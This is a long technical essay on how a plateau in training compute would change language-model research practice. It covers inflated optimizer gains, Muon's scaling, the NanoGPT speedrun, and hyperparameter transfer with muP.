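The advice to discount clever tricks combines three claims. Many reported gains were never real, because researchers compared a well-tuned new method with a badly tuned old one. Some real gains shrink as models grow. Some gains also overlap, so two tricks together save less compute than their separate results suggest.

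Only the claim that gains shrink depends on growth in compute. A false gain is false at every scale, and two tricks that solve the same problem overlap whether or not models keep getting larger. But the crossover formula shows that how long a shrinking gain stays useful depends on how fast compute grows.

On a plateau, developers would keep testing ideas on small models before using them in large ones, so gains that shrink as models grow would still cause some problems. But developers would no longer need to ask how a trick performs at sizes that nobody can yet train.

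### Gains that were never real

Much of the evidence concerns optimizers, the rules a training program uses to adjust the model's parameters after each batch of text. The standard optimizer is AdamW. Researchers have published at least eight others that supposedly reach the same loss about twice as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a benchmark first released in 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) traced many of these claims to a weak baseline. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW almost twice as fast at training a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore appear to nearly double training speed if its own learning rate was well chosen.

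To compare 11 optimizers fairly, Wen and colleagues tuned each one separately, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. The researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. After tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Results from partway through a run were misleading, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross late in training, when the learning rate falls.

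A much smaller study, *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), measured how much of one reported gain was false. It tested a modified version of Muon, a newer optimizer, that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When the modified and original versions used the same settings, the modified one had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. After Xin tuned them separately, the gain was 1.03.

The small remaining gain seems to be real, as the modified version did better in all four repetitions. The gain also grew with model size. Xin's models had between 1.9 and 15 million active parameters (those used for any one token), and over that range the advantage in loss rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte with tuning, but fell from 0.035 to 0.024 without it. A researcher who saw only the untuned comparison would have thought the trick was fading with scale, when the real part of the gain was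 growing. The models are tiny, and Xin ran only one repetition at each of the two larger sizes, so the growth may not continue.

A compute plateau would make it more valuable to correct false gains, though the gains themselves would be no more useful. If one better setting can almost double the speed of a widely copied recipe, a developer can save compute by tuning the method it already uses. The largest laboratories have probably already made the most obvious of these savings.

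### Gains that overlap

The best measurements of overlap come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led study. The researchers started with a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

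| Modern component | Component it replaced | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

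They then replaced the normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but they measured only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before Transformers. The separate gains in that comparison multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

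The researchers suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts don't fit the engine. Similarly, an old component can hurt performance more in a modern model than it did in the model it came from, which makes the newer component that replaced it look more valuable than it was.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the combined gains were 2.7 and 5.9, both still well below the predictions.

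Overlap on this scale makes a long list of small tricks much less attractive, and the same would be true on a compute plateau. Ten independent tricks that each gave a 1.2x gain would together give 6.2x. If they overlapped as much as the changes since the LSTM, the total would be about 3.4x, and if they overlapped as much as the four components, it would be about 1.5x.

### Whether real gains shrink

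The optimizer Muon is the best-studied test of whether the gains from clever tricks shrink with scale. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions, so that a few strong ones don't dominate.

Wen and colleagues found in their benchmark that the fastest optimizers all worked on matrices in a similar way, but that their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon no longer improved the model's average score on ten standard tests (67.0, compared with 67.2 for AdamW). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

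If these figures are right, Muon is the kind of trick that loses its value as models grow. At the same rate of decline, the gain would disappear at about 3 billion parameters. Model size usually grows with roughly the square root of compute, so a developer that started at 1.2 billion parameters and quadrupled its compute every year would reach that size in about 15 months. A developer that stayed at 1.2 billion would keep the gain of 1.1 for as long as the plateau lasted.

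A later paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the decline. The researchers suspected that the larger models in earlier tests had poorly chosen settings, so they worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With those rules, Muon and two similar optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept a gain of around 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly vanished when the researchers left the settings unchanged as the models grew. Muon's gain also fell below 1.1 at the largest size when they adjusted its settings by a rule that suits AdamW.

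Small mistakes matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed to reach it. A slightly wrong learning rate at the largest model size can therefore erase a 1.4-fold gain in compute efficiency, so that a trick that helps equally at every scale appears to help less as models grow.

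*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original benchmark by some of the same researchers, reports a way to prevent much of the decline. The method holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it indirectly through weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon trained about 10% faster than AdamW, while the modified version was 20 to 30% faster and its advantage grew with longer training. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

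The largest published comparison is from Nvidia. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on one to three trillion tokens, with up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Most were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, and they performed better when each adjustment used a very large batch of text. Results on practical tests of the 72-billion-parameter model were mixed. The model trained with Muon averaged 63.5 on coding, compared with 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics, compared with 84.0. The study matched the size of the optimizers' adjustments instead of tuning each optimizer separately, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

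Several leading developers now use Muon. Xin mentions Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points to a more precise version in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Others have stayed with relatives of AdamW. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company trained its 501-billion-parameter model with one called AdamC. These choices show what developers expect to work at large scale, but they don't measure the gain.

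There is another reason to doubt the prediction that Muon would lose at 7 billion parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer gives unreliable estimates. The fit is much more stable if all optimizers share the same exponents and each one multiplies efficiency by a constant. That formula assumes optimizer gains are scale-neutral, so its stability doesn't prove that they are. But the unreliability of separate fits is a reason to be wary of any forecast that relies on small differences between curves.

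Muon's advantage also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired comparisons that gave both optimizers the same data. By wall-clock time, AdamW was ahead on language models, because the standard Muon code took more than half the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem in image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, where Muon's overhead partly or fully canceled its advantage per step. Wen and colleagues report that good engineering can bring the overhead below 10%. If so, a developer with flat compute would have time to fix some of this loss through better engineering.

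A problem that is harder to solve appears after pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that, given enough pretraining data, AdamW produces a better model than Muon after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on more specialized data. Larger models needed less data per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. Muon's advantage thus shrinks with scale and becomes a disadvantage. This could affect a developer on a compute plateau too, because using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text might be enough to change which optimizer is better.

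The evidence doesn't support a general rule that real gains shrink as models get larger. Much of Muon's apparent decline seems to come from settings that researchers had not adjusted properly for larger models. A smaller part seems to come from measures on which Muon does get worse with scale.

### Gains that grow with compute

The largest gains in the history of language models grew with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, adjusted the learning rate for each size, and fitted scaling laws to the results.

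The removable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. When an older method has exponent α₁ and a newer one α₂, the compute-equivalent gain follows

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

which gives C^0.28 in this case. The Transformer's advantage therefore almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. On the fitted curves, the gain was 7.9 at a loss that both designs reached cheaply and 29 at a lower, more expensive one.

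By contrast, a Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the exponent. The researchers concluded that these changes are close to scale-neutral and that all the changes they tested together give a gain of less than 10x.

They then extended the curves to the compute of a large 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the methods of 2023 had a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and data contributed another 3.7. Developers made the second change after DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that they had been making models too large for their data. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The first two gains grow with compute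 and together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The total is the least reliable of these numbers. The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. The researchers tested how the total would change if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They report that the two changes whose gains grow with scale made up most of the total in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the total itself.

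The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any have done the same for LSTMs. The study itself raises the possibility that much better LSTM settings exist. Such settings could narrow the difference between the exponents, and the optimizer results make this a serious concern.

The study also covers only changes that had become standard by 2023. It did not test improvements in training data, and it cannot show how many useful tricks researchers passed over because they expected the benefits to fade as models grew. A trick that worked well at one model size but not at larger ones would have had little chance of becoming standard while models were growing.

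On this evidence, it was reasonable for a developer with growing compute to discount tricks. Scale-neutral changes contributed a factor of 2.6 out of more than 3,000, and getting the rest required training larger models. On a plateau, the two large gains would stop growing. A developer could not increase the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM without more compute, so a further factor of two or three from small changes could be a large share of the progress still available.

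A plateau would also remove progress that only appears to come from new ideas. In the researchers' example, a series of ever-larger Transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. The methods never change, but the Transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Anyone who expected the 63% rate to continue on a plateau would greatly overestimate future progress.

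New methods whose benefits grow with scale would also be harder to find, since they can look unremarkable or even harmful in small tests.

### A contest with a fixed target

The closest thing to research under a compute plateau is the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The target loss and the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 processors) are fixed, so contestants cannot improve by waiting for more compute. The starting point is a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

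METR reviewed the contest's history from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record made training about 4.6% faster.

METR classified the records by how original their ideas were, with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about a 21-fold speedup. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a factor of only about 1.5 to the total. Some shallow changes were as simple as installing a newer version of a software library. Another record, which made training 30% faster, came from adopting a new library for computing attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another.

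Contestants who pursued only major ideas would have missed most of this progress. They might also have missed Muon, one of the few contributions that METR rated a breakthrough, because it began as a trick for training a very small model quickly. Muon first appeared as the contest's third record and later spread to much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The pace of the contest is a poor guide to how fast research could go on a plateau. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but METR notes that most of the first 20 records borrowed existing techniques. METR also cites analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that measure progress from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed for a fixed model size and fixed data has fallen about 1.6-fold a year, and Whitfill's figure is similar.

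The slower rate is probably closer to what sustained research on a plateau could achieve. Over four years it would produce a 6.6-fold gain, while the rate Whitfill and his coauthors estimated for algorithmic progress in general, 3.5-fold a year, would produce a 150-fold gain. The difference is partly definitional, since a contest with fixed data and model size excludes gains from better data and from scale.

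Most of the speedrun's tricks also work on models that aren't very small. Training curves in the contest's public files show only slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size of the contest model. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

Some of those may be scale-specific gains, such as a learning-rate adjustment that suits only one model size. While models are growing, such a gain is worth little because the developer has to find a new one for every new model. In the speedrun it keeps its full value because the model size hardly changes, and the same would be true for a developer that trained several generations of models at one size during a plateau. The usual discount would be most clearly wrong in that case, because a result that fails to carry over to larger models may still be what the developer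 needs.

The contest gives too encouraging a picture of frontier research. A record run now takes about 0.2 processor-hours, so contestants can try an idea hundreds of times at full size. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 processors for almost four weeks. That is about 4 million processor-hours, roughly 20 million times as much. A developer at that scale has to look for tricks on smaller models, where it cannot see gains that appear only at full size.

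The contest's public records also include only the attempts that worked. Nobody knows how many ideas failed, or therefore how much work each success took. Techniques that contestants imported directly from elsewhere account for 6.7-fold of the speedup, compared with 1.6-fold for those they invented. During a field-wide plateau, there might be fewer new techniques to import.

The original code probably left more room for improvement than a leading laboratory's does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, discusses changes that make better use of given hardware. The author guesses that these changes might make an early, careless program 20 times as fast, but might only triple the speed of one that engineers had already spent months improving. These gains are limited because a processor cannot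 be busy more than 100% of the time.

The same post suggests why such work could be more valuable on a plateau. Engineers at growing companies constantly rewrite their software for larger clusters and new chips, often just to keep the processors as busy as before. If the hardware stopped changing, they could keep each improvement and build on it until they reached the ceiling. But much of the rewriting would continue if a company replaced its chips while its total compute stayed flat.

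### Which part of the discount survives

On a plateau, researchers should still doubt that a reported gain is real and that it will add to the gains they already have. But they should judge a trick by whether it helps at the scale where they will use it, and stop discounting it for what would happen at sizes they don't expect to reach.

Reflection AI's method for choosing changes to Beam comes close to this test. The company tries each proposal on increasingly large models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before training the final model with 23 billion. At each size it calculates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. It accepts a change only if the gain is reliable across sizes and the change doesn't make training unstable or harm performance on other tests. Occasionally it combines many accepted changes in a larger model to see whether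 they interfere with one another.

The company also makes its small models repeat their training data about as often as the final model will. Otherwise, the small models would train mostly on fresh text, and a trick that worked only on fresh text could pass every test and then fail in the final run.

These precautions would be just as useful if compute were flat, but the results could lead to a different choice. In the table's invented example, a developer tests two incompatible changes at up to 6 billion parameters. The last two columns are extrapolated.

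| Active parameters | 0.5 billion | 2 billion | 6 billion | 23 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the trick | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Gain from the scalable change | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

A developer that expects to train a model with 100 billion active parameters soon has some reason to prefer the scalable change, especially if the trick would be hard to remove later. A developer that expects to stay at 23 billion should choose the trick, even though its gain shrinks with each increase in model size.

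A plateau also lowers the gain needed to justify the effort. When compute quadruples every year, a constant 1.1x gain is worth about 25 days of waiting, which may be less time than it takes to test the idea. If compute grows by 20% a year, the same gain is worth about six months. If compute doesn't grow, no amount of waiting will match the gain.

Small gains are hard to detect, however. Reflection AI disregards any change in compute efficiency below 5%, because random differences between runs can be that large, and it finds results from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters uninformative. A typical speedrun record, at 4.6%, would fall just below that threshold. Combining several small changes can lift the total gain above it, but some of them may do nothing. Repeating the runs can also reveal smaller gains, but detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.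 If experiment compute were flat too, a developer would have enough to test only some of the small tricks that the plateau had made worthwhile.

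## Trust in settings tuned on small models

Muon's apparent decline at larger sizes came partly from settings that researchers had not adjusted as the models grew. Developers face the same problem in every large run, because they have to choose a learning rate, a weight decay and several other hyperparameters for a model that is too expensive to train more than once. They usually rely on hyperparameter transfer, in which they tune the settings on a small model (the proxy) and transfer them to the large one (the target).

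A compute plateau would weaken the case for trusting settings tuned on small models less than it would weaken the case for preferring scale or discounting tricks, although this trust could also look like a product of compute growth.

### Why the best learning rate drifts

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, so these sums have more terms in a wider network.

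Before training, the weights are random, so the positive and negative products of weights and inputs mostly cancel out. A sum of n such products grows only in proportion to √n, and programs compensate by starting wide networks with smaller weights. Training adjustments cancel less because they are calculated from the inputs and tend to line up with them, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the same amount whatever the width, so at the same learning rate, one training step changes a layer's output about 16 times as much at a width of 4,096 as at a width of 256.

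*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which made hyperparameter transfer a practical method, shows the drift in a small image classifier. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

Lowering a learning rate shared by all layers as the network widens does not fully solve the problem, because some layers don't sum over the width. The embedding layer, for example, looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a very wide network, a rate low enough for the other layers would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

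### How muP holds it still

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, gives each kind of layer its own rule, with the aim of keeping every layer learning at the same pace as the network gets wider. The table applies the rules for optimizers like AdamW to an increase in width from 256 to 4,096, so the multiplier m is 16. The learning rate of 0.008 is invented.

| Setting | Rule when width grows m-fold | Width 256 (tuned) | Width 4,096 (calculated) |
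|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | Divide by m | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate, output layer | Divide by m | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | No change | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Spread of initial weights, hidden layers | Divide by √m | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Spread of initial weights, output layer | Divide by m | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |

The developer does its whole search at width 256, then trains once at width 4,096 with the values in the last column. The output layer's initial weights shrink faster with width than the others because the network's predictions would otherwise grow without bound as width increases, starting after the first weight update.

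*Tensor Programs V* used the same two widths to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The proxy had about 40 million parameters, and the search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the target. The tuned model beat the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. The comparison was not clean, though, because the retrained baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the tuned model needed higher numerical precision to keep it from diverging during training.

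A smaller experiment on machine translation is more convincing because the researchers repeated each search 25 times. With the same compute, they could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Tuning the full model directly gave a median translation score of 35.00, while transferring settings from the smaller model gave 35.33. Copying the small model's settings without muP made training diverge. When both searches tried the same number of combinations, direct tuning did slightly better, but that advantage seemed to vanish as the number rose.

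### Where transfer holds and where it fails

Transfer across width has the best support, and many developers rely on some version of it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that several developers of open models have used variants of muP, and that Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4.

Kosson and colleagues nonetheless found that the theory behind muP holds only at the start of a typical run. Adjustments soon stop lining up with the inputs as strongly as muP assumes, and from then on wide and narrow networks need adjustments of the same size relative to their weights. With AdamW, that relative size settles in proportion to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If a developer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, the wide network's relative adjustments end up a quarter of the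 size they should be. Multiplying λ by 16 fixes this, so in the worked example a weight decay of 0.1 at width 256 would become 1.6 at width 4,096.

In tests on Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues got good transfer only with this correction. They argue that muP mostly acts as an extended warmup, the opening phase of a run when the learning rate rises gradually. A stronger warmup gave most of the same benefit.

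The best way to apply weight decay is unsettled. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that fading out weight decay as the learning rate falls let a model with 932 million parameters reach the same loss in about 30% fewer steps. The paper compared the two methods using identical settings, the kind of comparison that Xin found misleading.

Settings transfer less reliably across depth than across width. In *Tensor Programs V*, they transferred to deeper networks only with one arrangement of the normalization layers, and even then the best spread of initial weights did not transfer well. Later methods shrink each layer's contribution as the number of layers rises. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that the learning rate transferred across depth under two versions of this rule,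 one of which had failed in earlier work. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about depth.

Batch size, the amount of text the program processes before each adjustment, needs its own rule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues multiply both the learning rate and the weight decay by √k when the batch becomes k times as large. They expect the rule to fail for very large batches, because each adjustment becomes too coarse.

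They also found that, at a constant batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps, so a run 16 times as long needs about a quarter of the learning rate. Earlier work that they cite put the exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, which for the same run would mean keeping between 44% and 14% of the original rate.

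*Tensor Programs V* had reported, from small experiments, that settings transfer across changes in training time, among other changes. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) similarly reports that settings found with a billion tokens gave stable training and competitive results in longer runs. The findings are compatible, since a setting can work well without being the best.

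Kakao handled width and training length separately when it tuned the learning rate for a 155-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, first confirmed that muP kept the best learning rate constant as they widened a small model up to eightfold. They then trained proxy models on limited amounts of text, plotted the best learning rate against the number of tokens, and extended the line to 10 trillion. They kept depth fixed because they considered transfer across depths highly unstable. The large model trained stably, but that does not prove that the chosen learning rate was the best.

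A study from Shanghai AI Laboratory disputes that muP is the right rule at large scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained ordinary models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

η = 38.46 · N^(−0.222) · D^(−0.351)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula and muP were each used to choose settings for two larger models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula's settings gave better results for both models. The smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the formula's settings and 42.2% with muP's.

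Zhou and colleagues think newer designs have made muP less necessary. Many models now normalize some signals inside the attention layers, and with this normalization ordinary networks no longer showed the instability muP was meant to prevent. When the researchers left the normalization out of their measurements, the signals grew with width again. The study is evidence against one transfer rule but not against tuning on small models, because the formula also came from small models.

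New architectures can break transfer in ways that are hard to predict. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine Transformer layers with state-space layers, which read text by updating a running summary. The original muP theory does not cover state-space layers, and every scheme in the study failed the standard check for a correct muP implementation. Yet plain muP kept the same best learning rate from width 256 to 1,024 in all seven designs. The best learning rate drifted under rules that other researchers had derived for state-space layers, in all six designs that contained such layers. Neighboring tested rates differed by a factor of about three, so the study could have missed a small drift under plain muP.

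In other cases, researchers had to repair the method. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* found that the learning rate did not transfer in nGPT, a design that keeps weights and signals at a fixed size, and changed the scaling rules so that it did. *DistP* (2026) adapts muP to training in which copies of a model train separately and periodically average their weights. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) describes a method that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed under Muon and transfers the learning rate across width, depth and training tokens.

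A small gap in loss can still correspond to a large share of the compute. Seo and colleagues report gaps of up to 1.1% when they varied the batch size, which they regard as consistent with good transfer. A gap of that size could be equivalent to about 20% of the compute, by Qiu and colleagues' estimate.

### Three measures of transfer quality

Researchers have often judged transfer by looking at a graph to see whether the best learning rate moves. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, propose three measures instead. They start with a formula for the final loss of a network of width n:

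L(ν, n) = L∞ + A · n^(−α) + ½ · C · n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B · n^(−β))²

The first two terms give the lowest loss possible at that width. The last term is the extra loss from not using the best learning rate. It uses ν, the logarithm of the learning rate, because the loss curve is more symmetrical on that scale. The best value of ν approaches ν∞ as the network widens.

- **Predictability error** is the average squared difference between the formula and the measured losses. A high value means that training is too erratic for small runs to predict large ones.
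- **The robustness exponent**, κ = α − 2β + γ, describes how the penalty for ignoring the remaining drift changes with width, compared with the loss that widening can still remove. The ratio between the two is proportional to n^κ. If κ is −1, doubling the width halves it, and if κ is 1, doubling the width doubles it.
- **Asymptotic loss degradation** is the difference between L∞ for one set of scaling rules and the lowest L∞ among all the sets tested. It catches rules that transfer perfectly to a mediocre result.

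Kalra and Barkeshli used these measures to find out which part of muP matters. They compared muP with a standard scheme that lowers the learning rate of every layer, including the embeddings, as width increases. The two schemes had similar robustness and final losses, but the standard one had about three times the predictability error because its training was less stable. The schemes differed in four ways, and the researchers tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard scheme match muP on all three measures.

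In runs of 10,000 steps, a small amount of weight decay made the loss of stable schemes more predictable, but any increase worsened the final loss. When the researchers instead trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the harm to the final loss mostly disappeared, but κ rose to about zero, so errors no longer mattered less in wider models. This is probably because the number of steps then grows with the square of the width, while muP assumes it stays fixed. The largest models had about a billion parameters, with one run for each combination of settings.

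Mathematical theory covers much less. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, call transfer fast when the extra loss from not retuning becomes negligible compared with the difference in loss between the two model sizes. They proved that transfer is fast in a very simple network if the number of training steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. They also constructed a case in which the best learning rate converges as the network widens but transfer is still not fast.

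Two of Kalra and Barkeshli's measures, the robustness exponent and the asymptotic loss, describe what happens as networks keep getting wider, so they would be less useful to a developer under a compute plateau. If the target stays at one width, the developer can choose the rules that give the lowest loss there, even if those rules would do badly in a network ten times as wide. The developer would still need small runs to predict that loss.

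### What a plateau would change

muP does not depend on next year's compute. Its rules relate two models that a developer could train in the same month, and the drift they correct exists even if the larger model is no bigger than last year's.

A compute plateau would not make it practical to tune settings by brute force at full size. Kakao's final run used about 98 times as much compute as its five proxy runs together, so the proxies added about 1% to the compute used. Five full-size trials would have added 500%. If a final run occupies a company's computers for three months, 20 full-size trials would take five years on a plateau.

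But repeated runs at one size would make direct tuning easier to justify. Suppose a search at full size uses 20% as much compute as one run and finds settings that save 5% of the compute on every later run. After four later runs, the savings would equal the compute used for the search. In general, the number of runs needed is the compute used for the search divided by the compute saved per run.

| Cost of the search (share of one run) | Saving on each later run | Runs needed to break even |
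|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 |
| 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 100% | 20% | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 20 |

When each run is four times as large as the one before, settings that suit only one size save 5% of a single run's compute, which is less than the 20% used to find them. Settings that also suit the next size would make up for that 20% on the next run, since 5% of a run four times as large is 20% of the original. But a developer could probably have found such settings on a small model with much less compute. Direct tuning during a plateau is therefore mainly a way to find scale-specific gains.

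The size of those gains is unclear. The translation experiment suggests that direct tuning adds little after a thorough search on a proxy, at least when there are only a few settings to choose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' results allow for larger gains. They gave each type of component its own learning rate, weight decay and other settings. At 50 million parameters, a model with one shared set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. When they transferred the separate settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the advantage fell to a factor of 1.32.

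Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the advantage shrank because the settings transferred imperfectly or because separate settings matter less in large models. If imperfect transfer explains the whole decline, tuning at the larger size could save at most another factor of 1.7. Finding the full saving would take a search over many settings, and some combinations would make training unstable and cause sudden failures.

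A search that uses 20% of a run's compute also cannot include one complete run, so it has to use shortened ones, which can mislead. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 ways of lowering the learning rate during training, across five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Kim and colleagues partly avoid the problem by holding the learning rate steady and averaging recent versions of the weights, which lets them estimate the best rate for many lengths from the same runs. Random variation is another obstacle, and Reflection AI takes a saving seriously only if it is at least 5%.

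A method that needs less compute would be to treat the production runs as trials. Near its lowest point, the curve of loss against the logarithm of the learning rate is close to a parabola, which can be determined from three points. A developer that trained three similar models at slightly different learning rates could therefore estimate the best rate for the fourth with almost no extra compute. This works only if little else changes between the runs. With one large run every six months, the fourth would start a year and a half after the first, and by then the company would probably have changed the data or the architecture.

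How much developers need transfer also depends on which kind of compute plateaus. If final runs stopped growing while experiment compute continued to rise, full-size trials would gradually become feasible, and developers would need transfer less. They would need it more if final runs grew while experiment compute stayed flat.

A plateau could also lead developers to train in ways for which transfer rules are less certain, such as training a smaller model for longer on a fixed budget. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters, doubles the number of tokens, and keeps the depth and batch size fixed. Under Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rules, the hidden layers keep the same learning rate, because the increase for a narrower network cancels the decrease for longer training. The embedding layer's rate falls by 29%. Zhou and colleagues' formula lowers the rate for the whole model by 9%.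 These changes are small, but the two methods differ most on the embedding layer, which Kalra and Barkeshli found to be especially important.

Developers short of fresh text might also train on the same data several times. In one of Seo and colleagues' experiments, the model went through a small dataset about seven times. The best learning rate was 1.0 for training loss but 0.1 for loss on unseen text. A developer who tuned for training loss, as researchers often do when they test transfer, would have chosen a rate ten times too high. Weight decay and other settings that limit memorization also become more important when data repeats. *Tensor Programs V* lists these as settings that do not transfer, because their best values depend on both the amount of data and the model's size.

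If developers responded to flat compute by trying more new architectures, they would more often lack an established transfer rule. The hybrid models show that neither theory nor the usual check can reliably replace testing. A developer can test a new design with little compute by training it at three or four small widths and seeing whether the best learning rate changes.

### Extrapolating from small experiments

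Developers also use small experiments to choose data, architectures and training methods. These choices depend on how the options rank, so a small model can be useful even if it predicts every score badly, as long as it puts the options in the right order.

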